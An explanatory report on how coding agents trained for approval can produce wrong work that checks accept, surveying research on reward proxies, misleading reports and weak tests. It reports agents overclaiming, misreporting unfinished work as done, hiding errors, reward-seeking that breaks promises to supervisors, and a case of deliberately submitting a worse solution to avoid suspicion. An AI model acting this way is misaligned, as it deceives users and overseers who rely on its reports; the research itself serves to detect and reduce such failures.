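# Checking whether the work of coding agents trained to please users is correct

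## What has to be checked when an agent says it is finished

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, is a language model that edits files, runs commands and works through a programming task with little step-by-step supervision. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works on it for anywhere from a few seconds to most of an hour. When the agent stops and says the task is done, somebody has to decide whether to accept the result.

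That decision matters more as people write less of the code themselves. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions from open-source developers. In 41% of them, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that ended up in the project, and that share rose from under 20% to over 50% during the eight months of data. These developers are early adopters who work in public and agreed to have their sessions logged, so the share may well be different inside companies.

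### One session, from request to approval

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Code, uses "fix the failing tests" as an example request in its documentation. (A test is a small program that runs a piece of the code and compares the result with an expected value.) The agent might run the tests, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and then run the tests again. The output of each step goes back into the model and affects the next step. Real sessions are similar but longer. Baumann and colleagues found that more than 45% of agents' actions are shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, and that users typically make further requests before the session ends.

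The agent itself decides when to stop. According to *Loop engineering*, Anthropic's guide for users, an ordinary session ends when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context, and the user gets back "something it believes works". The agent then writes its own report of what it did, which may be a closing message, a summary of the changes or a ticked checklist.

The transcript is the full record of the run behind the report, including the agent's messages, its commands and their output. Claude Code saves it to a file on the user's machine. A transcript can run to hundreds of steps, and developers rarely follow each one. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report therefore often becomes the main account of what changed, both for the developer and for any later agent that picks up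 the work. OpenAI (2025) trained its Codex agent to cite terminal logs and files so users can trace statements in the report back to the record.

On a shared project, the change still has to get into the main version, usually through a pull request, which is a proposed code change that the agent or its user submits for review before it is merged. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request's page shows a description, the line-by-line differences, reviewers' comments and the results of any automated checks. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, opens the pull request and asks the person who assigned the task to review it. If the project requires approvals, that person's approval does not count, and another reviewer must approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. By default, the project's automated workflows also do not run on Copilot's changes until someone clicks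 a button to allow them, because such workflows can have access to passwords and keys. A reviewer may therefore find no independent test results on the page, only the agent's account of the tests it ran.

### Code, report and specification

Code is wrong if it does not do what its specification states. A specification is any statement of what the code should do, such as the user's request, a written issue or a set of tests. In one SWE-chat session, a user was getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created the tables, but the routine discarded every instruction because each chunk of its input began with a comment. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

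An agent's report is wrong if it misstates what the agent did or what the work achieved. In another session that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when it had gone from 6 to 10. The agent had saved the files properly, and only the count was false. A more serious form of misreporting is overclaiming, where the agent reports work or verification that its own transcript shows did not happen.

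Researchers define bad reports differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Yang and colleagues count any claim that contradicts the records or goes further than they support, even if nobody can show it to be false. By that standard, more than a third of the reports they sampled had at least one bad claim. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies the narrower problem of "false success", in which the agent asserts that it completed the task but the state of the system shows that it did not.

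The specification itself may also differ from what the user wanted. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and distinguished what developers explicitly instruct from what they intend. One developer, working on a web page of trending memes, asked "could we paginate?" The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the reader moves down the page. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Infinite scroll is a reasonable way to break up a long list, and a test written from the developer's request could easily have passed.

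Real requests often leave much of what the user wants unstated. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, compares tasks from the company's own engineers' sessions with tasks in public benchmarks. The engineers' descriptions were shorter, with a median of 390 characters against 1,185 to 3,055 in the benchmarks, but their tasks involved larger changes, with a median of 181 lines against 7 to 10. Even a request as specific as "fix the failing tests" doesn't rule out deleting the tests, which would leave none failing.

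An error in one of these places does not imply an error in the others. In the case of the miscounted to-do files, the work was sound but the report was false. Work can also be faulty when the report is accurate. In one session that could have ended this way, an agent rebuilt a plugin, an add-on for a larger program. It tested the plugin on its own, with a stand-in for the real program, and the test succeeded in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin "should start normally", but it hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues wrote out a faithful report, which would have been true even though the plugin was broken: the standalone test succeeded, and start-up in the real program remains to be checked.

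Some cases are harder to classify. In one, the agent merged a set of changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a different branch (a separate line of work) from the one the pull request tracked. The eventual fix was only to push the same work to the right branch. Still, the user did not have what they had asked for, and a reviewer who reran the tests would not have discovered the mistake.

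Tang and colleagues found faulty code and inaccurate reports in the same session 1.2 times as often as chance would predict. Finding one is therefore a reason to look for the other, though not a strong one.

### How these agents are trained

Developers of coding agents train a general language model further, usually with a mixture of methods. Early on, the model tends to learn by imitating recorded runs. Open agents commonly learn from runs whose final code passed the tests, according to *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from automatic tests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete training recipe from Amazon, in which the reward for the coding-agent stage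 is 1 if all the tests pass at the end of the run and 0 otherwise. Where no test exists, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model imitating them, rate highly. The *Rufus-Air* recipe puts RLHF last because a learned reward is especially open to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

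Commercial agents mix these signals more freely. Cursor's reward for Composer 2 covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with extra rewards for coding style and communication. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor also puts versions of the model into the live product, observes how users respond, and turns the responses into rewards.

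OpenAI trained the model behind Codex to match human style and preferences in pull requests and to keep running tests until they pass. The coding reward described in the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) combines test results with an automated judge's check of the submitted change.

"Trained to please" here includes training against human ratings, automated judges and test suites, since an agent trained against a test suite learns to produce whatever passes. The reward may also ignore part of what the user relies on. In the coding-agent stage of Rufus-Air, the tests check only the final state of the files, so a passing run gets a reward of 1 whether or not its closing message is accurate. Tang and colleagues suspect that current rewards favour correct code and responses that sound complete because honest reporting is harder to measure, though they did not test this. Using an AI judge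 to set the reward does not obviously help, since Advani found that such judges rely on confident closing language. Whether training for approval makes wrong work harder to spot is an empirical question.

### Two error rates

A false approval occurs when a check accepts work that is wrong. Two easily confused rates measure false approvals. The false approval rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong work that a check accepts. The error share among approvals is the share of accepted work that is wrong.

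Suppose an agent produces 100 changes, of which 30 are wrong. The reviewer approves 90% of the 70 correct changes (63) and 40% of the 30 wrong ones (12). Of the 75 approved changes, 12, or 16%, are wrong.

Now suppose the agent gets better at making wrong changes look right, and the reviewer approves 60% of them instead of 40%. Approvals rise from 75 to 81, of which 18, or 22%, are wrong. The agent still gets 70 changes out of 100 right.

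If an agent really has improved and makes 82 changes correctly, and the reviewer is back at the original 40%, the agent also gets 81 approvals on average, but only about 9% of them are wrong.

| Invented case | Right changes approved | Wrong changes approved | All approvals | Error share among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wrong, false approval rate 40% | 63 | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| 30 wrong, false approval rate 60% | 63 | 18 | 81 | 22% |
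| 18 wrong, false approval rate 40% | about 74 | about 7 | 81 | 9% |

Somebody who counts only approvals cannot tell the last two rows apart. If approval is the reward, training pays the same for both.

If *w* is the share of changes that are wrong, *f* the false approval rate and *a* the share of right changes that the reviewer approves, then the error share among approvals is *wf* / (*wf* + (1 − *w*)*a*). This error share depends on the agent as well as the reviewer, so it can fall even if the team's checking has not improved. The false approval rate is better for comparing reviewers, provided they face similar mistakes. It is not enough on its own, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a false approval rate of zero. It is also harder to measure, since somebody has to find out by other means which changes were wrong, including those nobody complained about.

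There are five main views on how to check a coding agent's work: run the code, prove it correct by machine, have a person who understands it approve it, have a second AI review it, or have the agent check itself and show its evidence. Their proponents disagree about how often agents misreport their work and whether a checker tends to miss what the writer missed.

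## How training for approval can make wrong code look right

Developers want coding agents to write correct code, but correctness is hard to establish, so they usually train on something easier to measure that tends to correlate with correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain how this can go wrong by distinguishing three meanings of "reward".

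The developer wants correctness, but finding out whether a program is correct may take experts with no time limit, or a large set of careful tests. Human judgement is the verdict of a person who has a few minutes to look at the program, and who therefore takes shortcuts, overlooks subtle errors and tends to approve assertive or long answers. Training uses far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers need a training proxy, which is an automatic substitute for human judgement, such as the model that imitates people's ratings in RLHF.

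An agent can raise the proxy score by removing bugs, or by leaving only the bugs that the proxy does not detect. On a problem at the edge of its ability, the agent may be able to write a program that handles the obvious cases but not one that is fully correct. The proxy score then rises while correctness stays the same.

A model that learns to exploit a proxy for human approval doesn't necessarily win approval from people. Wen and colleagues mention an older summarisation model that exploited an automatic score and produced barely readable summaries, which any reader would have rejected. Bad output gets past people only if they miss the same flaws as the proxy. A proxy that imitates people well will miss most of the flaws they miss, so making it more faithful to human judgement doesn't solve the problem.

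### Ten students, ten minutes per program

To test this on programming, Wen and colleagues first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate reference solutions from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. The puzzles have 34 tests each on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its puzzle.

The researchers had no large set of human ratings of programs, so they watched how evaluators worked. The evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided awkward inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers based the training reward on this habit, giving a program 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle and 0 otherwise. This crude reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with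 the evaluators' verdicts at only 0.49.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs the model wrote before and after this training for a sample of 250 puzzles. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own inputs, and did not know which version of the model had written it. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7% of programs, and their false approval rate rose by 18.3 points, from 29.6% to 47.9%. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise does not come from the trained model failing on different puzzles. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more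 tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort. A team that measures its reviewers' false approval rate on one agent therefore can't assume that the rate will be the same for the next agent.

The students' comments show why they accepted wrong programs. Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of a student's three to five tests, none of which had appeared in training. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so students gave up following the logic and relied on their tests. These programs also had fewer of the obvious places for bugs that students checked first, such as a line that might read past the end of a list.

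In one pair of wrong programs, the starting model put the key step in a separate function, where an evaluator could easily find the mistake. The trained model wrote nested loops that passed every test the evaluator tried. But its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for that puzzle, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the model only for passing all the tests. Correctness went up, false approvals rose much less, and the students' confidence matched the truth better. This control is the most useful part of the study for working out causes because only the reward differed.

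They also tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A probe had separated flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model trained with the two-test reward. One plausible reason is that the first model has two distinct modes for a probe to find, while the second may just have learned to write programs that pass easy tests, with nothing inside it to mark the failures.

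### How far to trust the result

The experiment is small and old. The model had 7 billion parameters and wrote short solutions to puzzles. Unlike a present-day agent, it did not edit files or use tools. There were only ten evaluators. Nine of them got worse, but the p-value for that change was 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05.

No human ratings entered the training for the programming task either. The experiment shows only that a model trained to pass two easy tests writes programs that people wrongly approve when they also rely on easy tests. That is less dramatic than a model learning to persuade people, but it is arguably closer to how developers train coding agents now. The all-or-nothing definition of correctness also hides some real progress. In another pair, the evaluator wrongly approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the full tests, but the starting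 model's program passed none.

The most detailed criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They concentrated on the other half of the study, a reading task in which a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. False approvals on this task had risen by about 24 points. They found in the experiment's code that the model was given only the opening of each story, which in 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model was given none of the story. Training under these conditions could not teach the model to answer correctly, so it could teach little more than how to sound right.

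They then reran one version of the reading task with the full stories, a newer model, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and their changes don't isolate one cause. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories, the model learned little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still did not appear. This makes the original reading result look fragile.

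Chandna and colleagues have milder objections to the programming result. The set-up cut off the end of about a third of the puzzle descriptions. It also capped the model's answers at 384 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun this task, and they say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. The control run offers some reassurance, because correctness still rose there under what were presumably the same length limits.

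Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique that the flaws in the rewards were deliberate, meant to imitate flawed supervision, such as a judge with no time to read a long article. They added that cutting inputs short is common outside the richest laboratories. So the two groups disagree mostly about how typical such flaws are of real training. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products whose makers trained on feedback from their own users. Cursor trains on that kind of feedback by turning users' reactions into rewards, though this alone doesn't show that its agent misleads anyone.

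### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

The students saw the whole program but ran out of time. A person who rates a coding agent often has another problem, because much of the work happens out of sight. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze mathematically what RLHF does in that case.

In one paper's main example, an agent has to install some software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can install it normally, in which case any error appears in the log. It can also install it with error messages switched off, or skip the installation. If the log contains nothing about the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the step or hid a failure.

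Here is an example of how this goes wrong, with invented numbers. A successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 (because it is harder to fix later) and skipping the step 0. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success appears in the log whether or not the agent hides failures. When the log is silent, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent skipped the step, and so values the log at −1.

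| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value the evaluator infers |
|---|---|---|
| Install with errors visible | 2 | 2 |
| Install with errors hidden | 1 | 2.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |

Installing with errors visible is the best choice, but training on this evaluator's ratings favours hiding them. With these numbers, training no longer favours hiding errors once the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 50%. Lang and colleagues trained agents in their own version of the example, and the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point their theory predicted.

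Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, and the evaluator reads a silent log as a 90% chance of a hidden failure. Skipping the installation is then the best choice, with a value of 0. But skipping leaves a silent log, which this evaluator rates at −3.6. Training therefore favours an open attempt, which avoids looking dishonest but will probably fail and has a true average value of −1.2.

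Lang and colleagues define these two failures by the evaluator's errors. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value falls short of its true value. Each error is zero if the difference goes the other way. Compared with some reference behaviour, an agent shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower, meaning that the agent has sacrificed too much true value to make a good impression. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

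They then prove that, under certain conditions, at least one of these failures must occur. Write *V* for the true average value of an agent's behaviour, *A* for its apparent average value, *O* for the average overestimation error and *U* for the average underestimation error. By definition,

*A* = *V* + *O* − *U*.

Suppose the behaviour that the ratings favour most isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour is rated lower. The favoured behaviour then has a higher *A* and a lower *V* than the best one, so its *O* − *U* must be larger. Either its *O* is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its *U* is lower, which is overjustification.

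The theorem assumes unlimited feedback, an agent that fully optimises for it, and logs that depend only on what happened. It also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. An ideal evaluator who did know could correct for hidden failures on average. One remedy is to include a model of what the evaluator can see in the training. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases and got the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, the feedback did not contain enough information to tell good behaviour from bad, and more feedback of the same kind would not have helped.

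The theoretical model also leaves out the agent's ability to address the evaluator directly, which matters a great deal for coding agents. In the theory, the agent affects the log only through its actions. A real agent also writes its own report, and false statements in a report are usually easier to produce than misleading logs.

### Paying for a claim that nobody can check

Automatic tests do not close this gap, since they can prove a program wrong but not right. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when such a gap teaches a model to bluff. They gave two small code models short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one planted error. The model could answer "correct" and collect a fixed reward without any check. Or it could answer "buggy" and name an input, which earned a reward only if the function failed on that input.

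Let *b* be the reward for answering "correct", *r* the reward for a confirmed bug, and *p* the share of attempts in which the model names an input that exposes the bug. On a buggy function, bluffing by answering "correct" always earns *b*, while an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. Training compares several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so as a first approximation the model should keep making honest attempts when *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the code models started with a *p* of 0.735. If *r* is 1, rewarding that model with more than about 0.74 for an unchecked "correct" should teach it to approve broken programs.

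This rule held up well in tests with the two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where no run with *pr* above *b* ended in near-total bluffing. Some runs with *pr* slightly below *b* also stayed honest, because the model's honest attempts improved quickly enough to earn more reward than bluffing. But when the reward for bug reports was so large that *pr* was three times *b*, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

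The models are small and the rewards are artificial, but the comparison carries over to agents. A grader can check the claim "The tests pass" by running them, but usually can't check "I have handled the edge cases" that way. If the reward for a confident closing message doesn't depend on whether it is true, an agent is choosing between a safe reward and a risky one, and the risky one becomes less attractive as the task gets harder and *p* falls. On this account, overselling should be most common on tasks that are both difficult and hard to check.

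### Reward-seeking in o3

The best evidence about a large model comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They worked at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and had access to saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. They wanted to know whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed its grader, the process that scores its output, would reward. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model with either aim behaves the same way, so ordinary testing can't show which aim it has.

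They changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that values honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test and behave as the test seems to require.

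Then they gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a copy from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%. On 14 other coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences in matters such as quotation marks also generally grew during training. Its tendency to side with one non-grader over another changed comparatively little.

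These copies had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they show that reinforcement learning made the model more responsive specifically to its grader, which the small-model experiments could not show. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos model, in which a model obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

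### Apparent-success-seeking in current agents

By 2026, users were describing something similar in released products. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt (2026) named it *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly to the detriment of other aims. His evidence is mostly his own heavy use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

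In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running any of the new code. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. In another case an agent set up some new machines with a script, saw the script print errors, and told him the job was done.

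Greenblatt suspects that these agents have a jumble of habits that earned high scores in training, rather than a hidden plan. He mostly blames poor grading of tasks that are hard to grade. He also warns that his usage is unusual, because he often runs agents for long periods without supervision on very difficult tasks that no program can easily score. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see less of this behavior. The bluffing experiments suggest roughly the same pattern, but one person's experience can't establish how common the problem is.

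### Rival explanations

Besides faulty rewards, another possible cause is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the model learns a different goal that happens to earn the same reward in training. The standard example is a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. An agent's reports could go wrong in a similar way even if the grading had no flaws. Open agents learn to imitate successful runs, most of which presumably end with a true message announcing success. An agent could learn from these to end every run with such a message, whether or not it succeeded.

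Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini for the result of some code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. On certain difficult requests of this kind, the model claimed to have done this when it had not, and they report that its private reasoning often showed the deception was intentional. They argue that this could be a predictable result of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering, but they also list other hypotheses, along with experiments that could decide between them.

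Incompetence can also lead an agent to present wrong work as right. After running hundreds of commands, it may lose track of what it did or not notice that a step failed. Greenblatt says that for many of his examples, he can't tell how much is misalignment and how much is lack of ability.

The remedy depends on which of these explanations applies. Better grading should fix a problem that bad grading caused, but it may do little about goal misgeneralisation, because a model whose only goal is its grader's approval already scores well under a good grader, so training has nothing to correct. Mistakes caused by incompetence should become rarer as models improve.

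The easiest way to start telling these explanations apart is to ask the agent. If it immediately admits that it skipped a step, it had the information and did not volunteer it. Greenblatt finds that agents typically do this, which is evidence against simple forgetfulness. The evidence isn't decisive, because the question tells the agent where to look, and he notes that agents sometimes take a request to look for problems as a hint that there must be one.

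Whether the errors favor the agent should be more informative. An agent that just loses track ought to forget finished work about as often as it imagines work it never did. Greenblatt has the impression that nearly all the errors make the agent's work look better than it is, and that the agent almost never volunteers doubts about the work's quality. Checking this would require counting errors on tasks where both kinds are equally possible. Even if most of the errors favored the agent, the count would not show whether they came from faulty rewards or from a habit of announcing success.

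To test whether the reward is the cause, someone has to change the training. Wen and colleagues replaced the two-test reward with one for full correctness and saw far fewer false approvals. This is strong evidence that the reward was the cause in that one small model. The equivalent for a current agent would be to train two copies that differ only in whether the reward depends on an accurate report. If the copy with the stricter reward still overstated the quality of its work on unfamiliar tasks, that would point to misgeneralisation. Only a developer could easily run this at full scale. The method that Højmark and colleagues used is a partial substitute. It changes the model's beliefs about the grader and leaves its abilities roughly unchanged, so a difference like 87% against 9% is very hard to explain as incompetence.

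Evidence from inside the model can also help, at least in principle. In one of their logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe before reinforcement learning began. After the model had learned to bluff almost every time, the probe could still read the right answer from its internal activity, so the model hadn't lost the ability to tell true from false. A similar technique failed on Wen and colleagues' programs, but that result is harder to interpret. The model may not have represented its own errors, or the probe may have measured the wrong thing.

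In April 2026, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the models of that time as current tasks were for current models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He expected it to last longest on work that even experts find hard to judge. In September, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reported that newer agents still claimed to have read files they had never opened. The agents' working memory had room for all the files and already held a record of which ones they had opened.

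## The view that running the code settles the question

The most direct way to check a program is to run it and compare what it does with what it should do. The main argument for relying on this is that a test's result depends only on the program's output, whereas confident prose can sway hurried people and AI judges. If a checkout charges £50 when the customer should pay £45, the test fails, however well the agent has explained its change.

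Tests also have practical advantages. They usually give the same result whoever runs them, and a failure comes with an input anyone can try. They are easy to rerun after every change, which matters when agents write a lot of code. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) argue that agents on long projects produce more code than any developer can review, so the automated tests become the only real check.

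The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran the model's programs and still approved wrong ones. Advocates of testing can fairly reply that this doesn't refute their view, because the students tried only a few simple inputs and needed better tests. The dispute is about how good a set of tests has to be, and whether ordinary projects have tests that good.

### One discount, several kinds of test

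Suppose a shop takes 10% off baskets over £40. An agent correctly writes a function that takes 10% off any amount over £40, but makes the checkout call it on each item instead of on the whole basket.

A *unit test* runs one small piece of the code on its own. A developer might call the function with £50 and expect £45 back. The test passes because the function itself is right.

An *integration test* runs several pieces together. Here it would put items in a basket, go through the checkout and check the amount charged. With one £50 item, this test also passes, since the item and the basket cost the same. A basket of two £25 items reveals the error. The customer should pay £45, but the program charges £50 because neither item costs more than £40.

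If the agent can see that second test, it can pass it by correcting the checkout or by adding a line that charges £45 whenever the basket holds two £25 items. To guard against such a workaround, the developer keeps some *hidden tests* where the agent cannot read them and runs them after the agent has finished.

All these tests require someone to work out the right answer in advance. *Differential testing* avoids this by running the new program and a trusted reference program on the same inputs. If the shop is replacing an old checkout that applied the discount properly, it can put thousands of past baskets through both versions. Any basket of cheap items worth more than £40 in total will produce a mismatch. Someone still has to decide which version is right, and an error that both versions share will go unnoticed.

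In *property-based testing*, the developer states something that should be true of every input, and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. A suitable property here is that the discount depends only on the basket total. The tool generates a random basket and another with the same total, then checks that both get the same discount. It might soon try one £45 item against a £30 item and a £15 item. The program charges £40.50 for the first basket and £45 for the second, so the property fails, and the tool has found the bug without anyone having to think of the two £25 items. But a program that took 20% off, or never gave a discount, would also satisfy this property, so the developer still needs some ordinary examples.

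*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. A tool makes copies of a correct program, puts a small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. A faulty copy that passes (a surviving mutant) usually reveals a gap in the tests. Suppose the shop now has the right program and tests for both baskets, and the tool changes "over £40" to "£40 or more". Both tests still pass, so evidently neither uses a basket worth exactly £40. Some surviving mutants are harmless because the change doesn't affect what the program does.

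None of these methods can tell the shop whether delivery charges count towards the £40. The rule doesn't say, so someone has to ask.

### A fix that removed the crash

A case from December 2025 shows how much depends on which test someone runs. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a change to Vendetect, a tool that looks for code copied from one project into another. Vendetect crashed for a user, who asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a complicated function that calls itself, rewrote it as a loop, and submitted a detailed pull request.

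The engineer, who had written the original function months earlier, found the explanation plausible. Claude's change stopped the crash, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed.

The function had been fine. The user's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, and the Mac's file system treated them as the same file. Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, reported an error, and Vendetect passed it on.

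Running the program to see whether it still crashes is a test, and the wrong fix passed it. The project's existing unit tests caught the problem straight away, so advocates of testing can reasonably count this as a success. But the tests could not identify the real cause, so the engineer had to restore the old code, reproduce the crash and debug it.

### How often passing patches are wrong

Most of the evidence on how far to trust passing tests comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023 and based on real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent receives the text of an issue that developers have since resolved and the code from before the repair. It has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests that decide its score. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others pass both before and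 after the repair, and check that the patch doesn't break anything else. The patch counts as a solution only if all the tests pass.

In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark became a standard measure of coding agents.

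Doubts about the scores appeared early. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 patches that had passed on the full benchmark and found several suspicious ones. Some changed different files than the developers had, and others handled only some of the cases.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) measured the problem more carefully on 877 passing patches from three tools. They first ran every test in each project. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original repair, so a patch can break something else without anyone noticing. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench failed tests the projects already had.

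They then used differential testing to compare the patches with the developers' own repairs. Their tool gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times on each version to discard tests whose results vary by chance. It found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the passing patches.

One example comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In a certain mode, SymPy could not create ordinary points because it misidentified their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The agent's patch switched off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, so the ordinary points worked and the benchmark's tests passed. The new test used a point with an imaginary coordinate. The developers' version raised an error, as it should, but the agent's version accepted the point.

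A patch that behaves differently may still be correct. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issue didn't specify what should happen where the two versions differed. Combining these results with the patches that failed the projects' own tests, they estimated that about 11% of passing patches are wrong. This estimate is probably low, since they counted every undecided patch as acceptable.

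Later studies wrote more tests and found that a higher share of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that its tests exposed errors in 15.7% of 584 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and 28.4% of 599 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They had GPT-5 write tests for the code each repair affects. They then used a form of mutation testing, in which GPT-5 wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and new tests to catch them. Of the patches collected from agents, 19.8% failed the strengthened tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

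| Study | Passing patches on SWE-bench Verified | How the researchers found errors | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | All existing tests, then comparison with the developers' repair and inspection by hand | About 11% (estimate) |
| *UTBoost* | 584 | Additional generated tests | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | Additional generated tests, strengthened with wrong patches | 19.8% |

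These figures are not directly comparable. When Yu and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on their own collection, only 105 of the 11,041 patches failed, about 1%. Perhaps the 584 patches came mainly from tasks whose tests were already known to be weak. The 19.8% figure also depends on how strict the new tests are. For 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of these tests wrongly required details of the developers' own solution. Yu and colleagues found these tests by hand and corrected them. Leaving out those tasks would lower the figure to 15.2%.

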